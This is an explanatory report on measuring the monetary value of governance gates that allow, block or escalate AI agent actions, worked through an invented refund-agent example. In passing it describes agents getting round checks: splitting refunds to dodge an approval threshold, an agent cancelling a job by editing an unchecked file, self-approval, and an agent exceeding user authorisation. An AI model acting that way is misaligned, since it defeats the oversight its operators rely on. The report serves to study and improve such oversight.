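# Measuring the expected value and avoided risk of AI agent governance decisions

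## What a governance decision is and what its value is measured against

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions in other systems, such as issuing a refund, deleting a file or sending an email. An organisation that runs one has to decide which actions to allow. It can do this with a gate, a check that rules on each proposed action before it runs. The gate may be a fixed rule, a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) or a person. It can allow the action, block it, or escalate it, which holds the action until a person decides. Each ruling is a governance decision, and most make or lose money. Blocking a fraud saves money, but blocking an honest customer's refund costs money, as does the time people spend reviewing doubtful cases. Valuing a ruling means working out how much better or worse off it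 left the organisation than some alternative would have, which is difficult because the alternative never happened.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote for companies, notes that there is no agreed definition of an agent. It instead describes common features, namely some independent planning and action over several steps towards a goal that a user has set. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) treat an agent's work on a task as a path of steps, where each step is a call to a language model, a call to an outside tool or a handover to another agent. The model picks each step during the task, so the same agent may take a different path each time it runs the same task. Nobody can therefore approve its behaviour through a single inspection before launch. A gate avoids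 this problem by assessing one proposed step at a time.

### One refund at the gate

*Getting started with Policy in AgentCore*, a tutorial from Amazon Web Services (AWS), builds a small gate of this kind for refunds. The agent has a tool that pays out a given dollar amount. Each call to the tool first goes to a gateway, where a policy engine checks it against the company's rules. The only rule in this example permits refunds under $1,000. The engine denies any call that no rule permits, and a single matching prohibition overrides any permission. In two test calls, the engine allows a $500 refund and denies a $2,000 refund, and it logs its decisions.

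That rule depends only on the amount, so it allows a swindler's $500 and stops an honest customer's $2,000. A valuation therefore needs to know both how the gate ruled on an action and whether the action was harmful. A false block is a legitimate action that the gate stops, and a missed harm is a harmful action that it allows.

The tutorial's gate has no way to escalate an action to a person. A retailer that does not want to refuse every large refund could add one. IMDA describes a similar arrangement, in which the agent works alone and needs a person's approval only at critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. The gate would then have three possible rulings, which *Faramesh* (2026), a design for an agent gate, calls PERMIT, DEFER and DENY. In that design, a deferred action stays suspended until a further signal arrives. The $2,000 refund would wait in a queue until a reviewer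 checked the order and approved or refused it. An escalated action still ends up either running or not running, but escalation adds a second judgement, which takes labour and causes delay.

Someone also has to decide how to treat an escalated request that nobody answers. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) treats a request as rejected if nobody answers within a fixed time, and *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) recommends the same. An unanswered escalation then has the same effect as a block, but after a delay. But where no person is actually in the loop, an agent may approve its own request, so *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* counts such requests as executed in its headline figures.

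The same kind of rule can apply to much more than refunds. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) gives a table of examples: blocking reads of credential files, escalating payments above a threshold, and requiring approval for emails to recipients outside a trusted list. These examples are illustrative, and nobody has yet tried them in production.

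The measured value of a governance decision depends on what counts as one action. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) discusses a support agent that avoids an approval threshold on refunds by issuing a series of small credits. Under the tutorial's $1,000 rule, four payments of $500 would appear in the log as four allowed actions and no blocks, although the customer would have received the $2,000 that the rule was meant to stop. Tallam proposes requiring approval for any action that pays out value, whichever tool the agent uses. An accountant would similarly count actions by their economic effect.

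Many designs add softer rulings. In *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a request to change something becomes a draft by default, and nothing happens in the target system until an operator approves it, so in money terms a draft is an escalation. A dry run provides information but doesn't change any outcomes by itself. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes a setting in which the engine checks live traffic against a new rule and logs what the rule would have done, without enforcing it. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar shadow mode for the guardrail on Uber's customer-facing agents, which helps the team find legitimate requests that its first list of permitted requests had missed.

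Other softer rulings change the action or what happens after it. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) includes a ruling that lets reversible actions proceed with a warning when some doubt remains. Tallam lists six responses beyond yes or no: pause, escalate, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the request, defer it, or roll it back afterwards. For example, cutting a $2,000 refund to $900 would produce a result that neither allowing nor blocking it could. Rolling back an action lowers its severity, which is the loss minus what the organisation can recover. The arithmetic for allow, block and escalate also applies to these rulings, but with more outcomes to value.

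### A refund agent with fixed numbers

The figures here describe an invented retailer and are used only to make the arithmetic easy to check. Its refund agent proposes 10,000 actions a month, of which 200 are harmful, so the base rate (the share of proposed actions that are harmful) is 2%. The gate's decisions on these actions are as follows.

| Proposals a month | Allowed | Escalated | Blocked | Total |
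|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 9,310 | 392 | 98 | 9,800 |
| Harmful | 30 | 70 | 100 | 200 |
| All | 9,340 | 462 | 198 | 10,000 |

A legitimate refund that runs gains the retailer $4 compared with having a person handle it, and a harmful refund that runs loses it $150. A false block costs $6 in rework and lost goodwill. Each escalation costs $5 in labour and delay, whatever the reviewer decides. A harmful refund that never runs costs nothing apart from any escalation. Reviewers are assumed to approve every legitimate refund that reaches them, though real reviewers would refuse some. They stop 80% of harmful actions (their catch rate), so they refuse 56 of the 70 harmful refunds in the queue and let 14 through.

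All these values share a zero point: a member of staff deals with the refund in the ordinary way.

### Expected value and the outcome nobody sees

To find the expected value of a decision, multiply the value of each possible result by its probability and add up the products. Take one of the agent's proposals at random and let it run. With probability 0.98 it is legitimate and gains $4, and with probability 0.02 it is harmful and loses $150:

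0.98 × $4 + 0.02 × (−$150) = $3.92 − $3.00 = $0.92

The 92 cents is the retailer's average gain per proposal over a long run, and no single refund earns that amount. The figure is sensitive to the base rate. At 3%, the same calculation gives −$0.62. It also measures the ruling's value at the time it is made. If a retailer allows a refund with good odds and loses $150, it has had bad luck, and the loss alone does not make the ruling a mistake.

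Some governance designs use only the loss half of this sum. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* multiplies the probability of harm by its impact and by the action's exposure, which measures how many assets or people the action affects. It calls the formula schematic because a full version would add up several different harms. Kaptein and colleagues keep gains and losses in separate units. Their gate should maximise the expected utility of the agents' tasks while keeping the expected number of violations within a risk budget. A budget of 0.1 means that the organisation tolerates an expected 0.1 violating tasks completing at any moment. This budget is attractive because a risk officer can use it without putting a price on a violation. But a $20 mistake uses up as much of it as a $20,000 one unless somebody adds costs to the model, which the paper says is easy to do.

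An action's expected value covers what might happen if it runs. Valuing a ruling on the action also requires knowing what would happen if it did not run. Statisticians handle this with potential outcomes, an idea that goes back to Jerzy Neyman and Donald Rubin. Every case has one outcome under each course of action, fixed in principle before anyone chooses. In the example, a legitimate refund is worth $4 if it runs and −$6 if the gate blocks it, so the ruling makes a difference of $10, because blocking the refund adds $6 of rework and loses the $4 saving. A harmful refund is worth −$150 if it runs and $0 if the gate blocks it, so the ruling makes a difference of $150.

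Only one of the two outcomes ever happens. The other is the counterfactual, which is what would have happened if the gate had ruled the other way. Once the gate has blocked a refund, no log can show whether the customer was honest, and estimating the counterfactual requires its own methods. The example avoids this problem only because its author filled in both columns.

### Three baselines

A gate makes thousands of rulings, and its value is a difference between two totals:

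value of the gate = expected value with the gate − expected value under the baseline

The baseline is the alternative against which the organisation measures. Three are in common reach, and in the example they lie far apart.

| Baseline | What happens | Value a month |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | All 10,000 refunds run | 9,800 × $4 − 200 × $150 = $9,200 |
| No agent | Staff handle every refund | $0 |
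| A gate that blocks everything | No refund runs, and staff redo the legitimate ones | 9,800 × (−$6) = −$58,800 |

The no-gate baseline suits a company that already runs its agent and wants to know whether the gate is worth having. A company that has not deployed an agent should use the no-agent baseline. The block-everything baseline is mostly useful as a warning. Kaptein and colleagues point out that a gate which blocks all tasks achieves zero violations and zero utility. In the example it does worse than zero, because every stopped refund leaves a customer to placate and work to redo. Almost any gate looks good by comparison. The retailer could raise the stated value of its gate by $68,000 a month just by switching from the no-gate baseline to the block-everything one.

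The zero for "no agent" assumes that the 200 harmful proposals exist only because the agent makes them, either through its own errors or because customers have learnt to manipulate it. If the same people tried to get these refunds from staff instead, and staff caught 80% of the attempts, 40 bad refunds would still go out and the baseline would be −$6,000. The example keeps the zero, but a real company would have to check whether the assumption holds.

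Even the sign of a result can depend on the baseline. Tallam cites CaMeL, a defence against instructions that attackers hide in the data an agent reads. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of email, banking and travel tasks, an agent completes 77% of tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. The result is a loss of seven percentage points compared with an ungated agent, but a gain of 77 compared with no agent. Neither figure counts the attacks that CaMeL prevents. Tallam thinks the comparison with no agent is the right one for regulated companies, since they would never put an ungoverned agent to work on their real systems. That is plausible for a bank's payments, but the argument is not backed by measurements from a deployed system, and a retailer might well run a refund agent ungated if the refunds were small enough.

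### What organisations can record now

Published metrics for agent gates come mostly from design proposals and vendor documentation, so they are better evidence of what organisations could record than of what they do record. Nearly all are rates or counts. Tallam proposes an escalation rate, the share of actions that go to a person, and a false-deny rate, the share of blocked actions that should have run. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) includes a human intervention rate, and *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026) tracks the share of tool calls with a recorded ruling and the number of incidents per agent per month. When a new rule is on a dry run, AWS counts the requests whose decision it would have changed.

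The retailer's escalation rate is 462 out of 10,000, or 4.6%. Three measures of much the same failing give different figures for its gate in the same month. The false-deny rate is 98 out of 198, or 49%. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) divides the same 98 false blocks by all legitimate actions and calls the result the false positive rate, which is 1% here, double the paper's limit of 0.5%. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) defines the false positive rate as the share of harmless runs that the system does not allow, which is 5% for the retailer if escalated refunds count as not allowed.

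All three require knowing which of the stopped refunds were legitimate, and a log of rulings does not contain that information. AWS advises operators to test a threshold on cases with known labels or, failing that, to sample requests from different score ranges and classify them by hand. Proposed record formats do not always include results either. *Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions* (Zagarella, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft with no standing as a standard, sets out audit fields for the assessed risk, the degree of oversight the policy required and whether the action met that requirement, but no field for the action's consequences or for a sum of money.

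Labels would still not give the cost of each error. On their own benchmark, Pal and colleagues cut the rate of wrongly approved cases from 25.0%, with a generic guardrail, to 4.7%. That is a large improvement in detection, but its value to Uber depends on the cost of a wrong approval, which may result in anything from a silly answer about the weather to a leak of internal information. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) reports separate rates for false allows and false reviews because different errors have different consequences, but these rates don't measure how serious the consequences are. One exception is *Act or Escalate?* (2026), which charges a labour cost whenever an agent hands a decision to a person and a larger error cost whenever the agent acts and is wrong.

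Without prices, we can't tell from the refund agent's false-deny rate whether a rule change helps the retailer. Suppose the retailer loosens a rule so that false blocks fall from 98 to 50 and two more harmful refunds get through. The false-deny rate drops to 34%. The 48 refunds no longer blocked are worth $10 each and the two harmful ones cost $150 each, so the retailer is $180 a month better off. If four more harmful refunds get through instead of two, the false-deny rate also drops to 34%, but the retailer is $120 a month worse off.

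## The value of allowed actions

An allowed action is worth the difference it makes to the organisation. To work that out, the organisation compares the result with what would have happened if the agent had not done the work. It then subtracts the cost of fixing the agent's mistakes and the losses from harmful actions that the gate let through:

value of allowed actions = gain over the replacement − rework − loss from missed harms

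The gain from an allowed action depends on what would have happened instead. If a person would have done the work, the gain is mainly the labour saved, adjusted for any difference in quality. If the work would have waited, as when a refund requested at midnight would have sat in a queue until morning, the gain is only the benefit of having it sooner. If nobody would have done it, the organisation saves no labour, and the gain is the value of the result minus the cost of running the agent.

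### Work that nobody would have done

Valuations often overstate the gain from an agent's work by pricing all of it at the cost of a person doing it. In a research note on 100,000 conversations with its model Claude, Anthropic had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken a person. The average was 1.4 hours, which Anthropic priced at $55 using US wage data. That figure measures the gain only if somebody would otherwise have paid it, and people ask a chatbot for many things they would never spend $55 on. Epoch AI, a research institute, gives the same warning about engineers' work on OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Some of the code would have been too expensive to write by hand, so the hours it would have taken without AI overstate the gain.

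METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, analyses this error in *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026). For example, suppose the retailer's staff used to write 100 follow-up messages a month to customers, at $5 each. An agent writes them for $1 each, and the retailer now sends 1,000. The retailer saves $4 on each of the 100 messages it would have sent anyway, so the gain is at least $400. Counting a $4 gain on all 1,000 gives $4,000, which is too much, because the retailer had not thought the other 900 worth $5 each.

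The true gain lies between the two figures. METR shows in a technical note to the post that the gain equals the area under the demand curve between the old and new costs. The demand curve shows how many messages the retailer would want at each price. If it is a straight line, the gain is $2,200. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people take on in bulk only because AI has made it cheap. The old quantity of such work is close to zero, so the higher estimate can be far too high.

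This problem mostly doesn't affect the refund agent. Customers decide how many refunds to request, and staff would have handled each request without the agent, so the $4 saving applies to every legitimate refund. If customers requested some refunds only because the agent pays within seconds, the saving would not apply to those.

The size of the error in office work is uncertain, but surveys suggest it is large. Between February and April, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the wording of the question. METR had expected a gap because people who can build an interactive dashboard in minutes will build one even if their project hardly needs it. The speed and value estimates are less trustworthy than the gap between them, since only about 2% of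 the people METR emailed replied, and developers in an earlier METR study had overestimated the effect of AI on their own task times by 40 percentage points on average.

### An experiment with human replacements

The most direct way to measure replacement value is to have people do the same work over the same period. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment in a setting similar to the retailer's. In August 2024, Alibaba randomly divided 647 customer service workers on its shopping platform Taobao into two groups. In one group, an AI agent answered standard enquiries while the worker supervised and could take over. In the other, workers answered the same sort of enquiry themselves.

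Chats that qualified for the agent were 16.8% shorter in the group that had it. The share of customers who returned with the same problem within seven days did not change significantly, but customers' ratings fell by 0.412 points on a five-point scale. Whether Alibaba gained on these chats depends on the price it puts on a dissatisfied customer, which the study does not give. Chat length also isn't the same as labour cost, because workers handled about three chats at a time.

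The average also combines very different results. The agent resolved 35% of its chats alone, and these were 64.6% shorter than comparable chats handled by people. A worker took over the rest. Those chats took 19.1% longer in total than if a person had handled them from the start when the problem was beyond the agent's abilities, and 40.8% longer when the monitoring software had detected a frustrated customer. This rework uses up much of the time saved in the chats the agent resolved alone. These estimates rely on matching similar chats, so they are weaker evidence than the randomised comparison.

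Some of the agent's value came from chats it took no part in. Workers who had the agent also finished their other chats 1.8% sooner, and customers rated those chats 0.091 points higher. Wang and colleagues attribute this to workers having more attention to spare. Adding up value action by action would leave out this benefit, even though the other chats made up 94% of the total. Agents have improved much since August 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a retailer would find today, but the study's design would still work.

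An action that appears to succeed can also require rework much later. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), a user study of coding agents, found that people who worked with an agent completed their first task more accurately but understood the resulting code less well. When they later had to extend the code, the agent did not make them more accurate. A company that valued the agent's work on the day of the first task would have counted the gain in accuracy but missed the later problems caused by its staff's poorer understanding of the code.

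### The allowed account of the refund agent

The retailer's gate allows 9,340 refunds a month without review, of which 9,310 are legitimate and 30 are harmful. Their value is:

9,310 × $4 − 30 × $150 = $37,240 − $4,500 = $32,740

The average allowed refund is worth about $3.51, compared with 92 cents for the average proposal when everything runs. The average is higher for allowed refunds because the gate removes most of the harmful ones, which make up 2% of all proposals but only 0.3% of allowed refunds. Refunds that a reviewer later approves also run, but each costs $5 to escalate, so they should be counted with escalations.

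The $4 in the example is net of rework. A company that measured only the labour saved at the time of the refund would have to subtract rework separately. If staff had to correct 5% of the legitimate refunds at $6 each, the average gain would fall by 30 cents and the account to $29,947.

The harm an agent misses should also be compared with the harm its replacement would have missed. If staff had handled the 30 swindlers' requests instead and caught 80% of them, six swindlers would still have been paid, so the agent would be responsible for only $3,600 of the $4,500 loss. Even that figure is probably too high, because requests that get past a gate are likely to be harder than average for people to catch too.

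The 9,340 allowed refunds would run and be worth $32,740 even without the gate, so none of that value can be credited to the gate when the baseline is having no gate. The no-gate total of $9,200 is this $32,740 minus the $23,540 lost on the 660 proposals that the gate would have blocked or escalated. The gate can add value only through those 660 proposals. Its effect on the allowed refunds is, if anything, slightly negative, because each check costs money. At one cent per check, the gate would reduce the value of these refunds by $93.

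Compared with having no agent, the allowed actions are worth the full $32,740. That value is attributable to the agent and the gate together, because the gate would have nothing to allow without the agent's proposals, and the agent would also run the 660 other proposals if there were no gate.

### Dividing a task's value among its steps

So far each refund has counted as one action, but a gate often allows or blocks the individual steps within a refund. Suppose the agent has to look up the order, check it against the returns policy and issue the payment. The retailer gains $4 only if all three steps run. To log a value for each allowed action, the retailer needs a way to divide the $4 among the three steps.

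One way to value a step is to remove it and see how much is lost. Without the lookup, the refund fails and the retailer loses the $4 gain, so this method credits the lookup with $4. It also credits the policy check and the payment with $4 each, for a total of $12 on a refund worth $4. Over a month, the 9,310 legitimate refunds would appear to be worth $111,720 before losses, three times the true figure.

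The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a joint effort, avoids this. A step's Shapley value is the value it contributes when the steps are added one at a time, averaged over every possible order. Three steps can be added in six orders. In each order, the first two contribute nothing because the refund is still incomplete, and the last contributes $4. Each step comes last in two of the six orders, so its share is 2/6 × $4 ≈ $1.33, and the three shares total $4.

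The general formula for a task with n steps is:

share of step i = sum over all sets S of the other steps of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

v(S) is the value the organisation gets if only the steps in S run, and |S| is the number of steps in S. The factorial term is the share of orders in which exactly the steps in S come before step i. In the refund, a step adds value only when both other steps are in S, which makes the term 2! × 0! ÷ 3! = 1/3.

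The removal figure is the right one for deciding whether to allow a single step when the other steps will run anyway. Suppose the expected loss from letting the payment run is $2. Leaving aside the cost of a false block, stopping the payment would save $2 and forfeit $4, so the gate should allow it. If the gate valued the payment at $1.33, it would wrongly block it. The Shapley value is useful when the shares have to add up to the total, for example when a company divides the savings from a refund between the teams that run the order database and payments. It can also divide an avoided loss among several controls.

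Removing one step at a time can also undervalue steps. Suppose the agent looks up each order twice, by order number and by email address, and either lookup would be enough. Removing only one loses nothing, so each lookup gets a value of zero, yet a rule that blocked both would lose the whole $4. The Shapley value is 33 cents for each lookup and $1.67 each for the policy check and the payment. Neither method gives the cost of the rule, so to measure it the retailer has to remove both lookups together, as the rule would.

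The Shapley value is also hard to calculate for long tasks, because the organisation would need to know the value of every possible set of steps, and twenty steps can form more than a million sets. Most of these sets will never occur, since an agent can't pay out on an order it hasn't found. The imagined orderings of the steps are a way to share the total fairly, and don't describe how the agent works.

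### More activity, less additional value

Speeding up the early steps of a process may produce much more activity but only a little more value when later steps depend on people. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured this in software development in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code, and matched each one who adopted an AI coding tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Three generations of tools together increased commits (saved sets of code changes) by 180%, but increased the number of projects developers worked on by only 50% and the number of releases they published by only 30%.

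The number of new apps generally increased across four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them. The data don't distinguish between these explanations.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. The model's elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It would be zero for the three refund steps, where extra lookups cannot make up for a missing payment. The estimate for software is also low, at 0.25, so a large increase in code adds little unless people can also review and release more of it. The researchers treat this estimate as suggestive; it comes from fitting a simplified model to autocomplete, the oldest kind of tool. Developers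 also chose when to adopt the tools, so some of the measured effect of AI may reflect developers adopting them when they are busy. As a check, the team looked at Docker, a tool for packaging software that involves no AI. Its adopters made 23% more commits in the long run, though this is far below 180%.

A company can double a measure of activity without learning what the extra work is worth. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their pull requests, which are proposed code changes that others can review before they are merged into the main code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

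Only part of that increase is due to AI. He and colleagues compared each developer before and after adoption, and with coworkers in the same month, and their main estimate is 1.46 times. They also looked for signs that developers were gaming the target. Pull requests had become larger, and longer working hours explained at most a fifth of the gain, so the extra work seems to be real. But the paper notes that these checks "do not show the value of the added code."

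The costs are easier to see. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on the main coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. If the tool caused the whole increase, each additional pull request cost roughly $45 in tool fees. That is cheap compared with an engineer's salary, but it excludes the time of reviewers, whose load doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%. The rates of reversed changes and follow-up fixes did not rise, which is some evidence that rework did not increase, but these rates don't count defects that nobody has noticed yet.

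A very large rise in activity may carry some information about value. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, notes that this does not mean eight times as much research, but he still estimates, using economic models, that a researcher's total output more than doubled. The estimate assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, and others at METR disagree with him.

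### The 25% claim and what randomised trials add

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user to approve actions through permission prompts. In auto mode, a classifier decides whether to allow them instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, among adopters on its Teams and Enterprise plans, users of auto mode "ship about 25% more PRs" (pull requests). If auto mode caused the increase, this would be a benefit of changing the approval gate, since fewer interruptions would let more legitimate work run.

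But Anthropic does not describe a comparison group or any adjustment for differences between users, and people chose whether to switch the mode on. Suppose that those who chose it already shipped 25 pull requests a month and everyone else shipped 20. The 25% difference would then appear even if auto mode had no effect. Such a gap is realistic, since early adopters of AI tools at the company that He and colleagues studied had nearly two standard deviations more output than other developers before adopting the tools. The 25% is weak evidence about the effect of the gate, and it measures the number of pull requests, not their value. A different design, such as assigning the mode at random, would remove this self-selection.

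How long an agent runs without stopping is an even weaker measure of value. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, which is largely to be expected when it no longer stops to ask for permission. A more useful case in the same article is an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three pull requests in the morning. Nobody would have worked those hours otherwise, so the gain is the value of having the three changes by morning instead of later or never, not seven hours of an engineer's pay.

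Random assignment also has difficulties once people are used to working with agents. METR (2026) randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of more than 800 tasks that 57 experienced open-source developers submitted from their own projects. AI reduced the time per task by 18% for developers who had taken part in METR's earlier trial (confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for new recruits (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). Neither result rules out zero effect. The earlier trial, in the first half of 2025, had found that tasks took 19% longer with AI.

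METR considers the newer data unreliable because developers avoided the randomisation. Some would not take part if it meant doing half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take the developer twenty. METR therefore thinks the true time saving is probably larger than measured. Yet counting 18 hours saved on such a task would overstate the value of having AI do it if the developer would otherwise have left it undone.

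## The loss avoided by blocked actions

The value of blocking an action is the loss the action would have caused, which has to be estimated because a blocked action leaves no result to measure. The estimate depends on whether the action would have run successfully, whether it would have done harm, whether a later control would have caught it, how much of the loss the organisation could have recovered, and whether a re-attempt (another try by the agent or its user at the same goal) will succeed despite the block.

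Severity is already net of recovery. The answers to the other four questions are probabilities, so the avoided loss is a product:

avoided loss of a block = P(runs) × P(harmful) × P(no later control stops it) × P(no re-attempt succeeds) × severity

Suppose the gate blocks a request for a $200 refund. The retailer usually recovers a quarter of the money it loses to fraud, so the severity is $150. Suppose also that the payment had a 95% chance of going through, a 50% chance of being harmful and a 90% chance of being missed by later audits, and that there is an 80% chance that no re-attempt succeeds. The avoided loss is 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 × $150 = $51.30, about a quarter of the requested amount.

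Each probability has to be estimated only for cases that meet the conditions before it. An audit might catch 10% of all bad refunds but far more than 10% of the ones the gate blocks, because crude attempts are easy for both to detect. Using the 10% average would then overstate the avoided loss.

Multiplying the number of blocks by an average loss assumes that all four probabilities equal one. More careful formulas still tend to omit later controls and re-attempts. For example, the loss formula in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* has no term for either.

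### Overlapping controls

Two teams can claim the same saving if nobody accounts for later controls. The UK government's *Fraud Prevention Savings Framework* (2026), which measures savings against a counterfactual, gives the example of a recovery team that would get back 20% of fraud losses if it worked alone. If an earlier control prevents 20% of the fraud, the team recovers 20% of the remaining 80%, or 16% of the original loss.

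The error can be much larger with stronger controls. The framework gives the example of a hypothetical home subsidy scheme in which a paper form causes 80% of fraud and error. A digital form would remove 90% of that, or 72% of the total loss, and a compliance team could recover half of whatever the scheme wrongly paid out. Adding the two savings separately would give 122% of the loss. In sequence, the digital form saves 72% and the team recovers half of the remaining 28%, for a total of 86%. The framework suggests working through controls in this order but warns that the estimates become less reliable at the later stages.

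Some losses are also larger than the single payment a control stops. When the UK's Department for Work and Pensions ends an overpaid benefit, it counts the weekly overpayment for as long as it would probably have continued, based on hundreds of thousands of past overpayments. A retailer could similarly argue that a fraudster who succeeds once will return, but it would need its own records of repeat fraud to estimate the added loss.

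### How an audit reduced a claimed saving

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme that mainly covers older people, has a Fraud Prevention System that flags suspicious billing for investigators. The contractors who investigate these leads reported savings of $586 million for 2014. In *The Fraud Prevention System Increased Recovery and Prevention of Improper Medicare Payments* (2015), auditors at the HHS Office of Inspector General certified $454.0 million of this as savings that the system had identified. The government could reasonably expect to recover or avoid paying only $133.2 million.

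The auditors excluded savings that the system had not contributed to. In one case, a contractor had opened an investigation from its own data and was already taking action when an analyst noticed a matching lead from the system. The contractor credited the system with the full $981,000 in savings.

The reduction from $454.0 million to $133.2 million largely reflects the difficulty of collecting money. In a later review, the HHS Office of Inspector General found that expected savings from overpayments and referrals to law enforcement were about 10% of the amounts identified, partly because slow referrals limited the opportunities to collect. Of the remaining $133.2 million, $75.2 million was a forecast of improper payments avoided by revoking providers' right to bill, and $28.8 million came from stopping or suspending payments on claims.

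Medicare's administrators publicised the larger figure as a 10-to-1 return, according to Health Data Management's *Updated Procedures Needed for Medicare Fraud Prevention System*. The auditors certified a return of $2.84 per dollar. The administrators said they would still base decisions about expanding the system mainly on identified savings, because recovery depends on many other processes and the system has benefits that are hard to quantify. Identified savings are a fair measure of how well the software finds improper claims, but the auditors were right that a decision to spend more on it should depend on the money actually saved.

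Estimates of prevented loss are also hard to compare over time. The UK government's *Cross-Government Fraud Landscape Report 2022/23 and 2023/24* leaves prevented fraud out of its five-year chart because the reporting method changed. Since 2022/23, departments have had to submit estimated savings to a review panel.

### The blocked account of the refund agent

The retailer's gate blocks 198 refunds a month. A report that multiplied them by the $150 severity would claim an avoided loss of $29,700. But 98 of the blocked refunds were legitimate and would have caused no loss. Compared with having no gate, each of these false blocks costs $10, made up of the lost $4 gain and $6 of rework and lost goodwill. The correct account is:

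100 × $150 − 98 × $10 = $15,000 − $980 = $14,020

If a fifth of the blocked harmful refunds succeed on a re-attempt, the retailer loses $150 on each of those 20 refunds, and the account falls by $3,000 to $11,020.

The example assumes that every blocked refund would have run and that no later control would have stopped it. With the 95% and 90% probabilities from the $200 refund, the avoided loss would be 100 × 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 × $150 = $10,260. Subtracting the same $980 for false blocks would leave $9,280.

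These figures use the no-gate baseline. Against a no-agent baseline, blocking the 100 harmful refunds avoids no loss, because the example assumes that nobody would have proposed them without the agent. The 98 false blocks would still cost $6 each, so the blocked account would be −$588 before any re-attempts.

### Re-attempts

Repeated attempts also inflate the count of blocks. If a swindler requests the same $150 refund three times and the gate stops every request, the log contains three blocks. A simple report would price them at $450, although the gate prevented only one loss of $150. An organisation should therefore group blocked actions by what the agent or user was trying to achieve before pricing them.

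Some gates are designed to let an agent try again after a block. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from early 2026, explains that a blocked agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer path without working around the restriction. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and asks a person. If the agent is running where nobody can answer, the process ends.

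The success rate of re-attempts has to be measured separately from the miss rate, because tries are not independent. An identical command will probably get the same ruling again, while a different route to the same end may have a much better chance. If tries were independent and a harmful action had a 17% chance of passing on each one, an agent blocked once would have two more tries before it reached three blocks in a row, and the chance that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.83² = 31%.

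An independent test of auto mode shows that an agent can sometimes get the same result as a checked action by a route that isn't checked. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on operations tasks such as cancelling old computing jobs. The classifier checks a command that would cancel a colleague's job. But the agent can also remove that job by editing a file that lists all the jobs, and auto mode allows edits inside the project folder without a check.

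The researchers ran the same 128 tasks with auto mode on and with no permission checks (the no-gate baseline). The classifier correctly blocked 27 unsafe actions, but the number of tasks completed safely rose only from 38 (29.7%) to 42 (32.8%). False blocks and unchecked file edits offset much of the benefit. With one run per task, the four-task difference could also be chance.

Retries can also reduce the harm from false blocks. Anthropic says a false block in auto mode leads to a single retry, after which Claude usually finds another way to do the work. A retailer cannot assume its false blocks do as little harm, because an honest customer who is refused a refund may shop elsewhere.

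### What a block means at different base rates

The retailer's account depends on knowing that 100 of the 198 blocks were correct. A log of rulings does not contain that number, but it can be calculated from the base rate b, the gate's catch rate c and its false-positive rate f, the share of legitimate actions that it blocks:

share of blocks that are correct = (b × c) ÷ (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

Anthropic reports a false-positive rate of 0.4% for auto mode, measured on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. On 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do more than the user authorised, the miss rate was 17%, so the catch rate was 83%. The table applies these rates to a million actions. The last column uses the retailer's figures of $150 per harmful action and $10 per false block.

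| Base rate | Harmful actions blocked | Legitimate actions blocked | Share of blocks that are correct | Average value of a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8,300 | 3,960 | 68% | $98 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 830 | 3,996 | 17% | $18 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 83 | 4,000 | 2% | −$7 |

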